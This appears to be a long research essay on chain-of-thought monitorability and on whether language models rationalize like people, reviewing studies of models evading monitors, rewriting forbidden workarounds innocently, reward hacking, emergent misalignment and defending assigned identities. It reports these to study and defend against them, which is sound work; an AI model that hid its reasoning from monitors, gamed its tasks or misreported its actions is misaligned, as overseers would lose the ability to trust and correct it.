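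A monitor could still catch a model that had stopped mentioning a bad goal in general, because the model might have to reason about a particular harmful action before taking it. Researchers would have lost evidence that the goal existed, though. When a person learns not to voice an ugly opinion at work, her colleagues also lose evidence of what she thinks, but they only ever had access to what she chose to say.

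### Less informative chains in GPT-6 Astra

Until recently, the evidence suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning left chains fairly easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that training at the largest scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much. Models were also bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains, which was reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study, published in March 2026, that tested more than 13 models on instructions such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in the chain. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, and one used a forbidden word four more times after noticing that it had used it. Reinforcement learning made the models more than ten times worse at following such instructions.

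GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such an instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Unlike in earlier models, this ability rose markedly in Astra during reinforcement learning. A model that can write in alternating capitals on request has more of the control that hiding something would require, though it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

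Astra's chains gave a monitor less information even when nobody had asked the model to conceal anything. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol act as the monitor and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a task. At most chain lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra's chains than with GPT-5.6 Sol's own. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed among longer chains.

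The differences that remained look more like human rationalization. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the patient, much like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave. On impossible programming tasks, Astra described forbidden workarounds in more innocent terms than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning but isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. On the same health questions, though, Astra's final answers were more open about the patient's influence than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Astra had not simply become less open.

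In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is largely confined to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. Although Astra is harder to monitor, OpenAI reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But part of the evidence for good behaviour comes from reading chains of thought, and that evidence weakens as the chains become less informative.

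It is still uncertain why Astra controls its chains better. OpenAI says that automated graders do not see the chain during reinforcement learning, and it is "fairly confident" that Astra was under no significant direct grading pressure. If so, the first route does not explain the improvement. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain it. It did find that this control rose together with the ability to solve problems without any chain. Estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain may have grown about tenfold.

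Architecture could still matter for that second ability. Astra uses looped transformers, in which the text passes through some layers several times before the model writes the next token. A 40-layer model that used all its layers three times could fit 120 dependent steps into one token instead of 40, so it would have less need to write anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, more because other companies might copy the technique and take it further than because of Astra itself.

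*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a later OpenAI study, supports a mixed explanation. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its ability to control the chain. They treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

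Much of the decline may therefore have little to do with pressure on the chain. A child learning long division writes out every step. An adult who is good at arithmetic writes only the answer because she no longer needs to write the steps, not because anyone trained her to hide them. Her reasoning has become private as a result. If models also stop needing to write out their steps, their reasoning will become more private, as people's is, and developers will lose some of the access that set the two cases apart.

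In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. This may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI's monitors can also see a model's actions. But seeing the reasoning as well as the actions doesn't always help. In an AI Security Institute simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

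Howe and Carroll saw this failure mainly in a small, old monitor, but here it occurred in one of the most capable models available. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. The two models also come from the same family and may share blind spots. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, monitors did substantially better when they saw the chain than when they saw only the actions. A chain can evidently either inform a monitor or persuade it to drop a correct suspicion, and nobody yet knows how to predict which will happen.

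### Whether to train on the chain at all

Some researchers think developers should never train on the chain, which they value because it is not directly supervised. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that chains may therefore contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, including an intention to misbehave. A grader that reads the chain would put it under the same pressure as the answer. The worked example of the eight programming attempts supports this view, as does the finding that training against a monitor can make chains less informative. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic add a practical argument, because nobody could fully establish whether they had done harm. A ban is easier to check than a judgement about how much pressure is safe.

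A strict ban on grading chains would be hard to apply consistently, though. Deliberative alignment already trains models on example chains that discuss a safety policy, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text written by older ones. If an older model's chains leave things out, its successor may learn to do the same even if no grader reads them. In its review, Redwood Research thinks that this inheritance and spillover from outputs could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and it warns activists and company staff against concentrating too much on a ban. If OpenAI is right that there was no significant direct grading, a ban would not have prevented Astra's decline.

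Those who think that some training is safe can point to the experiment by Bakker and Anwar. They did not penalize bad thoughts or reward chains that pleased a monitor. They rewarded chains for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single case, the gain is

log₂ [ p(output | chain) / p(output) ].

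Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 0.5 probability of approving a refund, then raises that to 0.9 after reading its chain of thought. If the model approves the refund, the chain has provided log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, of information about the decision. A chain that leaves the reader's estimate at 0.5 provides none, even if it sounds responsible. The reward doesn't require labels for good and bad reasoning, so the model isn't rewarded simply for looking innocent.

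Bakker and Anwar applied this training to three models whose chains had become less monitorable, one through compression of the chain, one through training against a monitor, and one through further training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. When they applied it to models with undamaged chains, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chain became more relevant to the final answer. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that any training on the chain must make it less trustworthy.

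It is weaker evidence that a developer could safely do the same to a model like Astra. Researchers who damage a model's chains themselves know what to repair, while OpenAI is still investigating what happened to Astra's. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish motivated reasoning from fair assessment. If a model looks only for excuses to approve a refund, and then approves it, its chain predicts the decision just as well as a fair assessment would. A chain that only stated the decision would too. Rewarding informative chains could therefore reduce the number unrelated to the answer without making the remaining arguments any less biased.

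OpenAI has not settled on either position. It says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without giving models an incentive to obscure their reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Under any such standard, a developer that trained on chains of thought would still need some monitors whose verdicts were never used as reward, so that it could tell whether the training had made the chains more honest or only more convincing.

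## Self-image in people and in models

People make excuses even when nobody is there to judge them. One common explanation is that they want to keep thinking well of themselves. If so, they carry this motive for rationalizing from one situation to the next. A language model would share it only if the model had a self-image, a lasting picture of what kind of agent it is, and distorted its reasoning to protect that picture.

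The comparison is difficult because large replications have failed to reproduce two well-known findings that psychologists used to support the explanation. Also, a model's self-image could be stored in several places, some of which last much longer than others.

### Excuses without an audience

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, its premise is that people feel discomfort when related thoughts conflict, which motivates them to remove the conflict. Festinger defined the amount of dissonance as the proportion of dissonant to consonant thoughts, with important thoughts counting for more.

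Suppose that, for the dieter who ate the last cookie, "I'm on a diet" has a weight of 4 and "it tasted good" a weight of 2. The ratio is then 4/2, or 2. If she adds the thought "it would have gone to waste", also with a weight of 2, the ratio falls to 4/4, or 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how an excuse could bring her relief even though nobody else heard it and she changed neither her diet nor what she did.

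In the 1960s, Elliot Aronson added a requirement to Festinger's version that the conflict involve the self. It must threaten a firm expectation about oneself, especially that one is moral or competent (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*). On this view, the dieter feels bad because she thinks of herself as disciplined. A 1983 study by Steele and Liu seemed to support the link with self-image. People who could first affirm a value important to them changed their attitudes much less, presumably because they already felt secure about themselves.

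Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. Someone who notices that she has walked to work every day for a month may conclude that she likes walking. Unlike dissonance theory, Bem's theory doesn't require her to feel discomfort or defend the self-image she forms this way. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* reports that psychologists came to see the two theories as covering different cases, with self-perception applying where attitudes are vague and dissonance where an act clearly contradicts a belief.

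The theory of self-concept maintenance, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008, holds that people cheat for gain, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. It therefore predicts that people will cheat a little and find an excuse for it. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The average report was 3.63, compared with an expected 3.50 if everyone had been honest and 6 if everyone had cheated as much as possible.

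That result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that most people cheated a little. If 5% of the participants had always reported a six and everyone else had told the truth, the average would also have been about 3.63.

### What the replications found

In their best-known experiment, Mazar and colleagues gave 229 participants a set of number grids and asked them to find the two numbers in each that added up to 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. Before the task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read in high school. After the task, half handed in their worksheets. The other half kept theirs and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they claimed to have solved.

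When cheating was possible, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. When it was impossible, the two groups solved 3.06 and 3.12. The moral reminder therefore seemed to eliminate cheating, supposedly by making people think about their own honesty.

Verschuere and colleagues had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment with 5,786 people, and the main analysis covered 19 of the laboratories. Among participants who could cheat, those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids than those who listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original experiment, they claimed 1.45 fewer. The theory predicts a reduction, but the largest reduction in the new interval is about a sixteenth of the original one.

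So there is no longer good evidence that recalling the Commandments reduces cheating. The wider theory has lost one of its main pieces of evidence, but it could still be true, because listing commandments may be a poor way to make people think about their own honesty. In the University of Amsterdam's *do moral reminders really reduce cheating* (2018), a comment on the replication describes the theory as "very appealing" and calls for more work to establish whether its evidence is reliable.

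Dissonance theory has had a similar setback. Its most popular test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which people write an essay against their own view. Researchers remind one group that taking part is voluntary and simply tell the other to write. The theory predicts that the first group will move further towards the essay's position, because the second group can blame the instruction for what they wrote.

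Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, modelled their replication on a 1983 experiment in which students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote arguments in favour of it. The 1983 experiment had only ten people in each group. Its Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 2.40. A value of 0.4 is ordinary in social psychology, and reviews that combined many induced-compliance experiments had found averages of 0.51 and 0.81.

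The replication involved 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It found no significant difference between people who had a choice about writing their essay and people who had little choice, but it did find one between people who wrote against their own view and people who wrote a neutral essay.

Writing an essay may therefore still change what people think, but free choice was the part of the experiment that tied this change to the self. A person who has just thought up several arguments for a ban might find them convincing, whatever her self-image. Bem's theory seems to have the same problem, because an observer would learn less about someone's attitude from an essay she had been told to write than from one she had chosen to write. The evidence from Steele and Liu is also less secure now, because they used the same kind of experiment with groups of about 20.

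Vaidis said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the results call into question whether induced compliance provides robust evidence for dissonance. This is a narrower claim than saying dissonance doesn't exist. A defender of the theory could say that one sentence telling people their participation is voluntary hardly makes them feel responsible for a short essay. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, examines military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people have given up far more than the few minutes it takes to write an essay.

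People do rationalize, sometimes in private, but it has become less certain that they do it to protect their self-image. Psychologists have not firmly established this motive in people, which matters when asking whether models share it.

### Conversation, weights and stored memory

A person's character, memories and current thoughts depend on one brain and constantly affect one another, whereas in a model they can be in separate places.

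The most immediate place for a model's self-image is the current conversation. Everything in it is available to the model as it writes the next token, including the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message. If the system prompt describes a cautious pharmacist called Ruth, the model can play Ruth for hours and refer back to what she said earlier. A character like this is called a persona, and if it exists only in the prompt, it is gone when the conversation ends.

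A model's weights persist across conversations, and ordinary conversations don't change them. They hold the model's general tendencies, such as being polite or describing itself as an assistant made by a particular company. Many copies with the same weights can run at once, and none has access to the others' conversations.

Some products have a third place, a stored memory. The system saves notes from one session and inserts them into the prompts of later ones until someone edits or deletes them. A note such as "advised the user to keep his shares" records something this assistant did, so it could give the model a past decision to defend. Of the three places, stored memory is the most like a personal history. But the model has this history only as text, with no independent recollection to check it against. A false note might affect the model much as the hints did in Mirtaheri and Belkin's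 experiment, where one hint was an earlier reply attributed to the model.

This separation makes some questions easier to answer about models than about people, because a researcher can delete the conversation, keep the weights and see what remains.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The best-known claim that a model has something like a self comes from an induced-compliance experiment. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write an essay about Vladimir Putin. They switched off ChatGPT's stored memory, so the essay could influence the model's later answers only through the conversation.

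In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers told it that it could choose which kind of essay about Putin to write, but that one kind would be more useful. They then announced an unrelated task and told the model to give its "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales.

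The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Writing in Putin's favour raised them compared with writing the statistics essay (Cohen's d = 2.16), and writing against him lowered them (d = 1.80). This could mean only that a conversation full of praise tends to continue with more praise. To test that explanation, Lehr and colleagues ran a second study with 900 conversations. The prompt again offered a choice of essay in half of them and required a particular essay in the other half. The table shows the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

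| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the favourable and unfavourable essays had an effect size of 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one. Lehr and colleagues argue that if GPT-4o were merely continuing the essay's tone, having a choice would make no difference. They conclude that it has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though not consciousness or free will. They also considered whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice and been more influenced by them as a result. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the quality and tone of 600 essays, and controlling for these ratings hardly changed the result.

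Compared with the control ratings, the favourable essay raised ratings by 0.946 without a choice and by 1.236 with one, while the unfavourable essay lowered them by 0.813 and 1.086. About three-quarters of the shift therefore occurred when the model had no choice, a condition in which dissonance theory expects little change. Choice also added nearly the same amount in both directions, which is odd because dissonance should arise when an essay contradicts its writer's beliefs, and essays for and against Putin can't both strongly contradict the same prior view.

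We can learn little from the size of the effects alone. Cohen's d divides the shift in ratings by their spread, which in a human experiment reflects differences among people who arrive with different opinions. Repeated answers from a single model probably vary much less, so the same shift on the rating scale would give a larger d.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the results can be explained without assuming the model has a self. If the model was persuaded by its own act of writing, they reasoned, it must treat its own text differently from text supplied by someone else. To test this, they repeated the first study through the chat interface, through OpenAI's API, and with the whole exchange in one block of text. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user supplied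 a finished one. In all three versions, ratings moved toward the essay's position whether the model or the user had provided it.

This accounts well for the three-quarters of the shift that occurred without a choice. It doesn't account for the rest, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice. They argue against that comparison more generally, saying that small changes in the format or meaning of a prompt can greatly change a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues gave no evidence that the wording about choice was different in kind from other such changes.

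Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a "functional analogue" of selfhood could mean little more than behaving as people with selves are supposed to behave.

GPT-4o responded to choice as classic dissonance theory says people do, but the nearly 5,000 people in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues did not. Most psychology textbooks discuss dissonance, so the model may have learned the published pattern without the process that was supposed to cause it. A useful comparison would show the model a transcript in which a different assistant freely chose to write the essay. If that raised the effect just as much, the effect would not depend on the choice being the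 model's own.

### Character learned in training

Training can give a model a lasting character that appears even in conversations unrelated to the training examples. This holds even if the Putin experiment shows only the influence of a conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the misconduct goes well beyond anything in the training data.

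Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on their tasks also misbehaved in other ways. When the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

A simple calculation suggests why. Treat the model as a mixture of two characters, a well-behaved assistant with a weight of 95% and a cheat with a weight of 5%. Suppose that the assistant cheats on 1% of tasks and the cheat on 90%. An observer who saw one act of cheating should raise the probability that it came from the cheat to

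0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

If the prompt says that cheating is allowed, even the well-behaved assistant might do it on 80% of tasks. The same observer would then calculate

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06,

and learn almost nothing about character. Training doesn't perform this calculation. But it does make the rewarded text more probable, and strengthening the cheat is an effective way to do that in the first case and a poor one in the second.

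This pattern resembles Bem's theory, in which people draw conclusions about themselves from an act and its circumstances. Permission to cheat makes the act weaker evidence about whoever performed it, as an instruction was supposed to do in the essay experiments. But the process is different, because the training update changes the model's tendencies directly, without the model having to look back at what it did and draw a conclusion.

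The resulting character is less unified than the word "character" suggests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then added a system prompt asking for answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the code examples. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%.

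The same thing happened with recipes. One version of GPT-4o was trained on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting had a related weakness. Models trained with it no longer misbehaved on standard tests, but prompts that resembled the training prompt could bring the misconduct back, even if they were harmless or said the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the training text came from the model itself or included reasoning, as it probably would in Anthropic's training. The experiments were small and artificial, and they trained models on examples rather than with reinforcement learning, so the rates may not carry over to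 commercial models.

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models learn "conditional personas" as well as unconditional ones. People also behave differently in different situations. An accountant who is scrupulous at work may cheat at golf, but she remembers doing both, so a friend can embarrass her by pointing out the inconsistency. A model may show one persona when a prompt mentions fishing and a polite one otherwise. The two share weights, but neither has any record of the other's conversations. The model could reason about the inconsistency only if it appeared within a single conversation or in stored notes.

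### Having a persona and defending it

A model can present a persona consistently without reasoning to protect it, just as an actor can play a vain king without minding when a critic insults the king. Researchers have shown many times that models present consistent personas, whether the personas come from prompts or from training. To show that a model also reasons to protect its persona, they would need evidence that it distorts its reasoning when something threatens the persona, and distorts it less when the same threat concerns somebody else.

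Matyas and colleagues used Gemma 2, a model from Google, to simulate the participants in three classic experiments on attitude change. In one, a participant turned pegs on a board for half an hour and then received a small payment to tell the next person that the task was enjoyable. Each simulated participant had a personality and a set of formative memories. Without further instructions, the participants showed no tendency to defend these personas, and their attitudes didn't change in any of the experiments.

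The attitudes did change once the researchers wrote a psychological theory into the simulation as a series of steps. In the version based on Festinger, the model listed the participant's behaviour, attitudes and beliefs, and looked for conflicts among them. If it found an important conflict, the simulation recorded that the participant felt discomfort. The model then proposed three ways to resolve the conflict, chose one and added it to the participant's memory. In the version based on Aronson, only conflicts with the participant's moral or competent self counted. Versions based on Festinger, Aronson and Bem all reproduced the classic results.

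This shows that a model can carry out the reasoning that dissonance theory describes and keep the result in memory. It also suggests that a persona and a life story aren't enough to start that reasoning. But Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the versions with a theory behaved as expected, and Gemma 2 is an old model. The lack of change in the simplest version is therefore weaker evidence than the same result would be in a test designed to look for change.

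Experiments on the stability of models' identities come closer to finding a defence of self-image. In one, researchers offered models several descriptions of what they were, such as a set of weights or a stable character, and one that contradicted itself. The models' responses clearly disfavoured the contradictory one. A follow-up gave five models an identity in the system prompt and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to switch to each of several identities, including the one they already had. Many of the identities contained planted contradictions, such as stating both that the model persists from one conversation to the next and that nothing persists.

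On average, every coherent identity still scored higher than its contradictory counterpart. But models rated a contradictory identity much higher when it was in their own prompt. In 36 of 48 set-ups, the model gave its own contradictory identity the highest average rating, and in the other 12 it gave it the second highest. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this, because they always preferred the identity they had been given. GPT-4o rarely mentioned contradictions in any identity, while Grok 4.3 often found them in the alternatives but overlooked those in its own prompt.

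Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed contradictions in its own identity and often rejected that identity. Sometimes, though, it argued that the contradictions reflected genuine uncertainty, or that somebody had planted them and it could ignore them. The follow-up found no such elaborate excuses for contradictory identities that were listed as alternatives. One would expect this asymmetry if a model were reasoning to protect an identity.

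There are more ordinary explanations. Models learn to follow the system prompt, and one that begins "you are" in effect instructs the model to accept the description. A model asked about switching may also treat its present state as the default, a reason that Grok 4.3 often gave in its answers. The follow-up was a quick study that reported no margins of error. The identity its models favoured also depended largely on the paragraph in the prompt, and it changed when a researcher replaced that paragraph, even though the weights stayed the same. At most, then, a model may defend an identity for the length of a conversation, and nobody has shown that one reasons to protect a lasting self-image.

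The excuses in Howe and Carroll's experiment might be an example of the missing behaviour. Their models could have ignored the constitution, but they often produced arguments that it supported the choice they had been trained to prefer. Such arguments would let a model keep the persona of an assistant that follows its instructions. However, a model with a strong preference and a prompt telling it to discuss the constitution would probably produce them too. Researchers could test the two explanations by training the same preference into two models, one with a principled character and one openly indifferent to rules, and giving both the same constitution. If the excuses protect a persona, the principled model should make more of them.

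Stored memory would allow a more direct test. Researchers could start a new session by giving a model a note that either it or a different assistant had broken a rule the day before, then ask the model to judge how serious the breach was. If it judged its own breach more leniently, that would suggest self-protection, though it could also be imitating the excuses in human text. To separate these explanations, researchers could let the model affirm its values first, as Steele and Liu did with people, and describe the procedure in terms that no textbook uses.

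## Human experiments on motivated reasoning repeated with models

If a model's excuses have the same cause as a person's, whatever makes people more biased should make models more biased too. Psychologists have studied these influences on people for decades, and researchers can test them on a model by giving it the same instructions, evidence and questions. If the model doesn't respond as people do, it may lack the human cause, at least in the form the experiment relies on. A match is harder to interpret, because a model trained on human text could reproduce people's behaviour for different reasons.

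### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most of these experiments rely on the distinction Kunda (1990) drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* between accuracy goals and directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. For example, someone looking for a dentist in a new town has an accuracy goal, but a dentist's mother who wants to conclude that her son is the best in town has a directional goal.

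Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving mistakes worse consequences without making any one conclusion more attractive. For example, they tell participants to expect to justify their judgements to other people. Participants then usually think more carefully and rely less on stereotypes and first impressions. However, the extra thought can lead them to give weight to irrelevant information.

A directional goal affects which memories and rules come to mind. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones. She can't believe whatever she likes, because she tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and sometimes she fails. But she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, so she overestimates her own objectivity.

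Kunda also discusses a 1970s objection that every experiment on motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. The student, for example, might expect good marks simply because she has usually had them. This objection is even harder to answer for models, since we can't assume that a model wants anything.

### Political studies without a persona

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 with 8,558 human participants in total. They tested ten models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. The design called for 3,574 responses, apparently from each model. They use "base" LLMs to mean ordinary chat models with no persona in the prompt, though the term usually means models with only pretraining.

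In one of the original experiments, participants read a summary of a 2007 American energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. The summary said that the law was backed by the participant's own party, by the other party, strongly by both, or weakly by both, or it mentioned no endorsement. Some participants learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. This was meant to create a directional goal by reminding them of their loyalty, since it is awkward to explain why you are a Democrat just after opposing what Democrats support. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to create an accuracy goal, and a control group received neither instruction. People who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party than the control group did, while the accuracy instruction made no difference.

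Pate and colleagues compared models with people using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on how the conditions rank. For every pair of conditions, it checks whether the model and the people agree about which has the higher average. If C pairs agree, D disagree and there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The energy study had 14 conditions besides the control, which makes 91 pairs of conditions, and GPT-4o mini's tau of 0.53 means it ordered about 70 of them as people did. The table shows tau for each model and study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and a dash means the model gave too few answers.

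| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Taxes and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53* | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.03 | – | – | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | 0.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.42* | – | – | – |
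| Mistral 4 Small | 0.30 | – | – | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31* | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.28 | – | – |

Only three of the 22 correlations are significant, and none is strong. In the fracking and nanotube study, the models supported both technologies almost unanimously in every condition, so there was little variation to compare with people's. That column is therefore weak evidence about motives.

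The other 18 cells are empty because models declined to answer, sometimes with the explanation that an AI has no opinions. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a comparison if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any one condition. Refusals depended on the experimental cues. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku declined only when it had to justify a party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most often when they were not told to justify anything. The table therefore over-represents models that rarely decline to answer survey questions.

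Refusals probably don't explain the poor match, though. When Pate and colleagues asked the five non-reasoning models to give their reasons before answering, the models answered far more often, leaving only 3 of 20 cells empty. The only significant correlation was then −0.41.

The models agreed with people somewhat more about the strength of arguments. The study of oil drilling and immigration made some arguments stronger than others, and the ratings of six of the seven models with enough answers correlated moderately and significantly with people's. In the study of taxes and education, the arguments stayed the same and only the political cues changed, and no model's ratings correlated significantly with people's. We would expect this if models respond to an argument's content but not to the social pressure around it, though the drilling study also varied party cues.

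Where the original results were split by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left. But a left-leaning model has no party, so it has little to justify when told to defend its party affiliation, and it doesn't have to face other Democrats after the survey as a human Democrat does.

### Models given a political identity

Models' results look much more human when the models are given a persona. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (ACL 2026 Findings), Dash, Reymond and colleagues tested eight models with eight personas based on four political and socio-demographic attributes. With a persona, models were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. This alone is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because a persona might distract a model from the task.

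The other task, from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013), asks people to interpret a small table of results that is easy to misread. In an invented example, crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns, and in 45 of 50 cities that did not. The 150 stands out, but crime fell in only 75% of the cities with a ban and in 90% of those without one. Kahan and colleagues presented their table either as a study of a skin-rash treatment or as a study of gun control, to see whether people read the same data differently when the answer mattered to their politics.

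An American study found motivated reasoning, and reported greater polarization among people who were good with numbers. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) also found motivated reasoning among 746 Western Europeans who read about immigration policy, but did not find greater polarization among those who were good with numbers.

Dash and colleagues found that models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. If this is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% correct to 76%. The 90% figure is the largest effect, so the typical one may be much smaller. But distraction would make a model less accurate whichever side the evidence favoured, so this result is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than the headline result.

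Prompts meant to remove the bias were largely ineffective. This may be because a model told to be both a conservative and objective can follow both instructions by writing like a conservative who, like the motivated reasoners Kunda described, believes she is being objective.

### An identity to imitate

Both sets of results fit the explanation that the bias appears when the prompt supplies an identity to imitate. Human text contains many examples of partisans explaining away inconvenient statistics, so a model given a partisan persona is likely to produce the same kind of reasoning. The models without personas had no particular partisan to imitate. Pate and colleagues similarly suggest that any motives models show may depend heavily on their personas.

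One of their own checks is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They repeated the fracking and nanotube study with personas that matched the original participants' demographics, including party and ideology. The models' answers changed but still didn't follow the human pattern, with every tau below 0.24. Perhaps an identity produces bias only when it clearly favours one answer, as it does with gun control but not obviously with carbon nanotubes. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known.

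A bias can also appear when the identity stays the same. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. Each model read a document with an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, along with a company expert's reassurance. In some trials, the prompt added that the model's primary objective was to maximize profitability. The prompt also warned against escalating routine matters and against missing serious risks.

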